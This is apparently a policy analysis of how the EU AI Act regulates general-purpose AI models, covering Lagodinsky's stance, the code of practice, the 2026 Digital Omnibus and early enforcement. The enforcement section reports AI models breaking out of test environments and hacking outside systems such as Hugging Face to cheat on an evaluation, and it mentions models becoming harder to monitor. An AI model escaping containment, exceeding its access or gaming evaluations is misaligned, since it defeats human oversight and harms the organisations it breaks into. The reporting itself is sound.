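How well the law matches Lagodinsky's position depends on what he meant by "high-impact AI systems" in November 2023. If he meant only the most powerful models, the law gave him nearly everything he asked for, and its duty to report serious incidents went beyond Article 28b. If he wanted Parliament's rules to apply to every foundation model, the law fell well short, because this chapter does not require providers of models below the threshold to reduce risks, correct biases or secure their models against attack.

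Lagodinsky had also asked for "future-proof" rules. The final law partly meets this request by letting the Commission change the threshold and the documentation requirements, though this helps only if the Commission uses that power in time.

### Reactions to the final text

Lagodinsky made no known public statement on the December deal. Reuters' *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023) includes reactions from his Green colleague Kim van Sparrentak, who spoke about surveillance, and the liberal Svenja Hahn, who said the negotiators had prevented "massive overregulation of AI innovation".

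When Parliament adopted the Act in March, Lagodinsky called it "a quantum leap towards ethical and sustainable AI governance" in his group's press release and said that Europe did not want an "AI-wild west" (Greens/EFA, 2024). He welcomed the bans on certain uses of emotion recognition and predictive policing, and the mandatory assessments of the impact on fundamental rights. His one regret was that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust". He did not mention general-purpose models, although his praise for the new environmental obligations may have covered the duty to document a model's energy consumption.

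His silence on the GPAI chapter is weak evidence that he approved of it. He seems to have left the subject to van Sparrentak, as in June 2023. If so, his statement shows little about what he thought of the rules for models.

Van Sparrentak said that the group had fought an "unprecedented Big Tech lobby", especially over the largest models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. She said these models would now have to be "fully tested before entering the EU" and be more transparent about their training, data and energy use. This somewhat overstates what the Act requires. Providers of the largest models must evaluate them, but they can do the testing themselves and do not need approval before release. They must publish a summary of the training content, but only have to give energy figures to the authorities on request.

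Two days after the negotiations ended, Hacker (2023) welcomed the deal in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, but called the minimum standards for all models "a tiger too toothless" because they covered little more than transparency and copyright. He again asked for safety and cybersecurity duties for every provider, and added mandatory red teaming and a system to prevent illegal output. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25 operations at the time. He repeated his call for a threshold of 10^24, which would have brought in GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard. At that threshold, both models in the example above would be in the stricter tier.

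His objection is strongest for models like the smaller of the two. Someone may be able to use such a model to write malware, yet the GPAI chapter does not require its provider to test for this. The Commission can move the model into the stricter tier, but only case by case, and it may learn of the danger only after release. Hacker also wanted outsiders to take part in red teaming and vetted researchers to have a right of access to models, so that the public would not have to rely on the companies' own results.

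Some of his other proposals would have been harder to defend. He recommended prohibiting the open-source release of models trained with about 10^23 operations, because users can easily remove a downloaded model's safety features. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach that threshold with only about 1.1 billion parameters. Although he wanted much stricter rules, he approved of the codes of practice, the part that came closest to the governments' plan. He called them "an excellent development" because they would draw on industry expertise and give companies legal certainty.

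Industry associations made the opposite complaint. Bitkom (2023) said that the compromise "overshoots the mark" by regulating models as a technology, regardless of how people use them. It welcomed the codes but objected that they would cover only a small part of the requirements, most of which were "rigidly set out in the law itself". In *A milestone agreement, but at what cost* (2023), DIGITALEUROPE, the European digital industry's trade association, criticised a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" and warned that compliance would take up a lot of companies' resources. The attempt was not really last-minute, since Parliament had voted for such rules six months earlier.

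Bitkom's complaint about the codes only partly fits the final text. Providers can use a code to show compliance with all the main duties in Articles 53 and 55, which leave open much of how to comply. The Commission can update the computing threshold and the lists of required documentation without a new law. But neither the Commission nor the companies writing a code can remove a duty that legislators put in the Act, and Bitkom and Lagodinsky took opposite positions on that point.

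## The code of practice and enforcement, 2025 and 2026

The final Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts started drafting the code in September 2024, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, as Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Torchio and Goodger (2025) describe the code in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies develop technical standards.

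Between 2023 and 2025, the dispute shifted from whether providers should have legal duties at all to which risks those duties covered, and Lagodinsky again took the stricter position.

### The third draft

In the first draft of the code, the experts told providers to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, according to Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. In the second draft, they dropped the word "disinformation" but kept large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference. Both drafts also covered large-scale discrimination.

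In March 2025, the third draft moved risks to democratic processes and fundamental rights onto a separate list "for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". The official summary of changes described them as additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

The company with the 400-billion-parameter model is in the Act's stricter tier. Under the second draft, it would have had to examine whether its model could cause large-scale discrimination, for example by ranking job applicants unfairly in thousands of recruitment tools. Under the third draft, it could have skipped this and still cited the code as evidence that it was complying with the law.

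### The letter to Virkkunen

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Lagodinsky, his Green colleague Kim van Sparrentak, the rapporteur Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune of the EPP, the Social Democrat Petar Vitanov and the liberal Svenja Hahn. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had led the negotiations for the Council during Spain's presidency. Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's other rapporteur, did not sign.

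Hahn's signature is notable because she had praised the December 2023 deal for preventing massive over-regulation. Artigas's matters more, since it means the claim about the negotiators' intentions did not come from Parliament alone. But a letter with eight signatories from four political groups and the Council is weak evidence of Lagodinsky's own priorities, and a court would in any case start from the text of the law.

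The signatories argued that risks to rights and democracy are systemic risks, which providers in the stricter tier must assess and mitigate under the Act. They cited Article 1, which gives the Act's purpose as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. They also cited the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which expressly includes harm to fundamental rights and to society in general, and Recital 110 in the preamble, which gives examples such as harm to democratic processes, discriminatory content and disinformation.

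They then accused the drafters of confusing which models enter the stricter tier with what a provider must assess once its model is there. Article 51 governs only entry, which can follow from a model's capabilities or a Commission decision. The signatories compared this to the Digital Services Act, under which a platform that counts as very large must assess a whole range of risks to society. They argued that the risks of a designated model are significant by nature, so a code should not filter them again by severity.

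Finally, they cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that legislators cannot delegate the essential rules on a subject. They argued that a code of practice therefore could not narrow what Parliament and the Council had agreed. They called the attempt to do so "dangerous, undemocratic" and asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

### The case for the drafters

The signatories quoted only part of the definition. Article 3(65) also requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants too, so the drafters could reasonably doubt that such bias is specific to advanced models. The definition's reference to capabilities also weakens the distinction between designating a model and assessing its risks.

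There is also a practical argument. Whether a model discriminates depends a lot on who uses it, for what and in which language, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. A provider with limited time for testing might do more good by checking whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon. France, Germany and Italy made a broader version of this argument in 2023.

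But the drafters' reading does not justify making the whole category optional, because the same definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm. Some risks to democracy may also grow with a model's capabilities, since a model that argues more persuasively is probably better at manipulating voters. The most defensible reading is that a provider has to check whether its model poses a systemic risk to rights or democracy, but may conclude that a particular bias does not qualify.

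The first reactions to the letter were conciliatory. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP and one of the drafters, told Meyer that the drafters looked forward to further discussion as they prepared the final version. The Commission withheld its position until that version was ready. Benifei thought pressure from the United States had influenced the third draft, but after a meeting with the AI Office he was optimistic that the drafters would reverse the changes.

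### The final code

The Commission published the final code in July 2025, two months late and three weeks before the duties took effect. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories commit, among other things, to keeping a standard documentation form for each model, respecting paywalls when they collect training data, and setting out which systemic risks they are prepared to accept.

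In the safety chapter, the drafters chose something close to the middle reading. Every signatory with a model in the stricter tier must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider risks to fundamental rights, among other broad types of risk, when looking for further systemic risks. This goes further than the third draft, but it gives a provider much more room than the four named risks do to conclude that it has nothing to assess. A year later, a Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026) listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside those four.

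Lagodinsky, Benifei, Voss, van Sparrentak and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara objected, according to Andrews, that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened the provisions on assessing and mitigating risks. Voss, who posted their letter on LinkedIn, said the group still thought the code narrowed the scope of the Act and created legal uncertainty.

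They also complained about the procedure. Most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes to it. The complaint was fair, since the companies that would have to follow the rules had apparently seen them before the legislators did. However, Parliament has no formal role in drafting the code, so this was hardly a breach of the Act.

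Benifei's position was more mixed than the joint letter suggests. In a separate statement, he said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He added that providers had won concessions and now had no excuse not to follow the code. Industry groups thought the concessions were too small. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said the code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

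Most of the large providers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has the same legal duties as the signatories, but must find another way to show that it meets them.

### Lagodinsky's complaint about energy data

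The Act requires a provider's technical documentation to state or estimate how much energy the model consumed. In October 2025 Lagodinsky, acting on his own, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that the code exempts providers when energy data are missing. He argued that this violated the binding text and made the transparency duty unenforceable, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*.

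Lagodinsky's objection to the exemption is strong, because a provider that can leave out the electricity figure when nobody gave it the data has little reason to demand the data. The exemption has some justification, since a company that rents its computing power may not know how much electricity the data centre used, and the owner may not tell it. But the Act already allows for this by accepting estimates.

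The complaint also raised the question of who is responsible for correcting a code. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission had told the complainant that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it to match the Act. The Ombudsman does not name the MEP, but the complaint is evidently Lagodinsky's. If the Commission is right, a code can contain a clause that contradicts the law and still serve as evidence of compliance, as long as the code as a whole is adequate.

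Lagodinsky also wanted the Commission to approve the code through an implementing act, a formal decision that would have given it general validity throughout the EU. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). She asked the Commission to address the energy clause, explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code, and say how it would decide on an implementing act. She can recommend changes but cannot order them. The inquiry was still open when Anjinho discussed her office's work in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

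### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, Parliament and the Council superseded part of that inquiry with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Its best-known change postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product safety law. The law did not postpone the duties of GPAI model providers.

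For GPAI models, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mainly changes the status of the code and the work of the AI Office. It removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, a power Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to use. According to recital 41, approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

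Lagodinsky therefore did not get the formal approval he wanted, but the reasoning supports the legal argument he had signed in March 2025. If following the code does not create a presumption that a provider complies with the Act, the Commission can still find that a signatory has neglected a risk to fundamental rights. It is unclear whether the Commission would do so when the company had followed a code that the Commission itself had accepted.

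The legislators also extended the AI Office's authority to more of the products built on AI models. The Office already had sole responsibility for a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. It now also has this responsibility if two companies in the same group developed them, for example if one subsidiary trained the model and another built the chatbot. There are exceptions for some sectors that have their own supervisors. For the systems it is responsible for, the Office can carry out on-site inspections and impose periodic penalties, within limits set by the law.

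A smaller change concerns bias, which Parliament had tried to address in 2023. Providers of any AI model may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. The new article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, whereas Parliament's Article 28b would have required every foundation model provider to check its training data for it.

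The other change is to Article 25, which requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The amended version expressly covers suppliers of AI models. For example, a small firm making a tool for judges will need an agreement setting out the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act. Open-source licensing does not exempt the supplier of a GPAI model from this requirement. The requirement was postponed with the other rules on high-risk systems, so it does not apply yet.

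### Enforcement

The duties for GPAI providers applied from 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not enforce them with fines or demand access to a model, so in spring 2026 it depended on companies' goodwill. IAPP reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure to get access, if needed, once its powers started in August.

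Those powers, including the power to impose fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit responsible had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In the omnibus, the legislators called on the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but they put this in the preamble and made it subject to the EU budget.

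The Office had its first serious cases before its powers began. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Soon after, Anthropic said Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. An EU official quoted by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public.

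In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, writes that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and also mentions a hacking incident involving Meta's models. The unit has 36 staff, roughly one for each company that has to answer.

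The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate questions in October, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

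It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed its reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the models were still unreleased, the companies can argue that their tests were exempt. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release.

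The incidents involved cyberattacks and loss of control, two of the four risks that the code requires signatories to assess, and both companies had signed it. This gives some support to the drafters' choice of priorities. It also shows that a provider can commit to assessing a risk and still fail to prevent it. The incidents do not test the point on which Lagodinsky and the drafters disagreed.

In November, The Future Society and two other organisations asked EU leaders to enforce the Act and the code in full. Two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the appeal. According to Uuk, they were concerned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Parliament had accepted self-assessment in June 2023.

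On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research.
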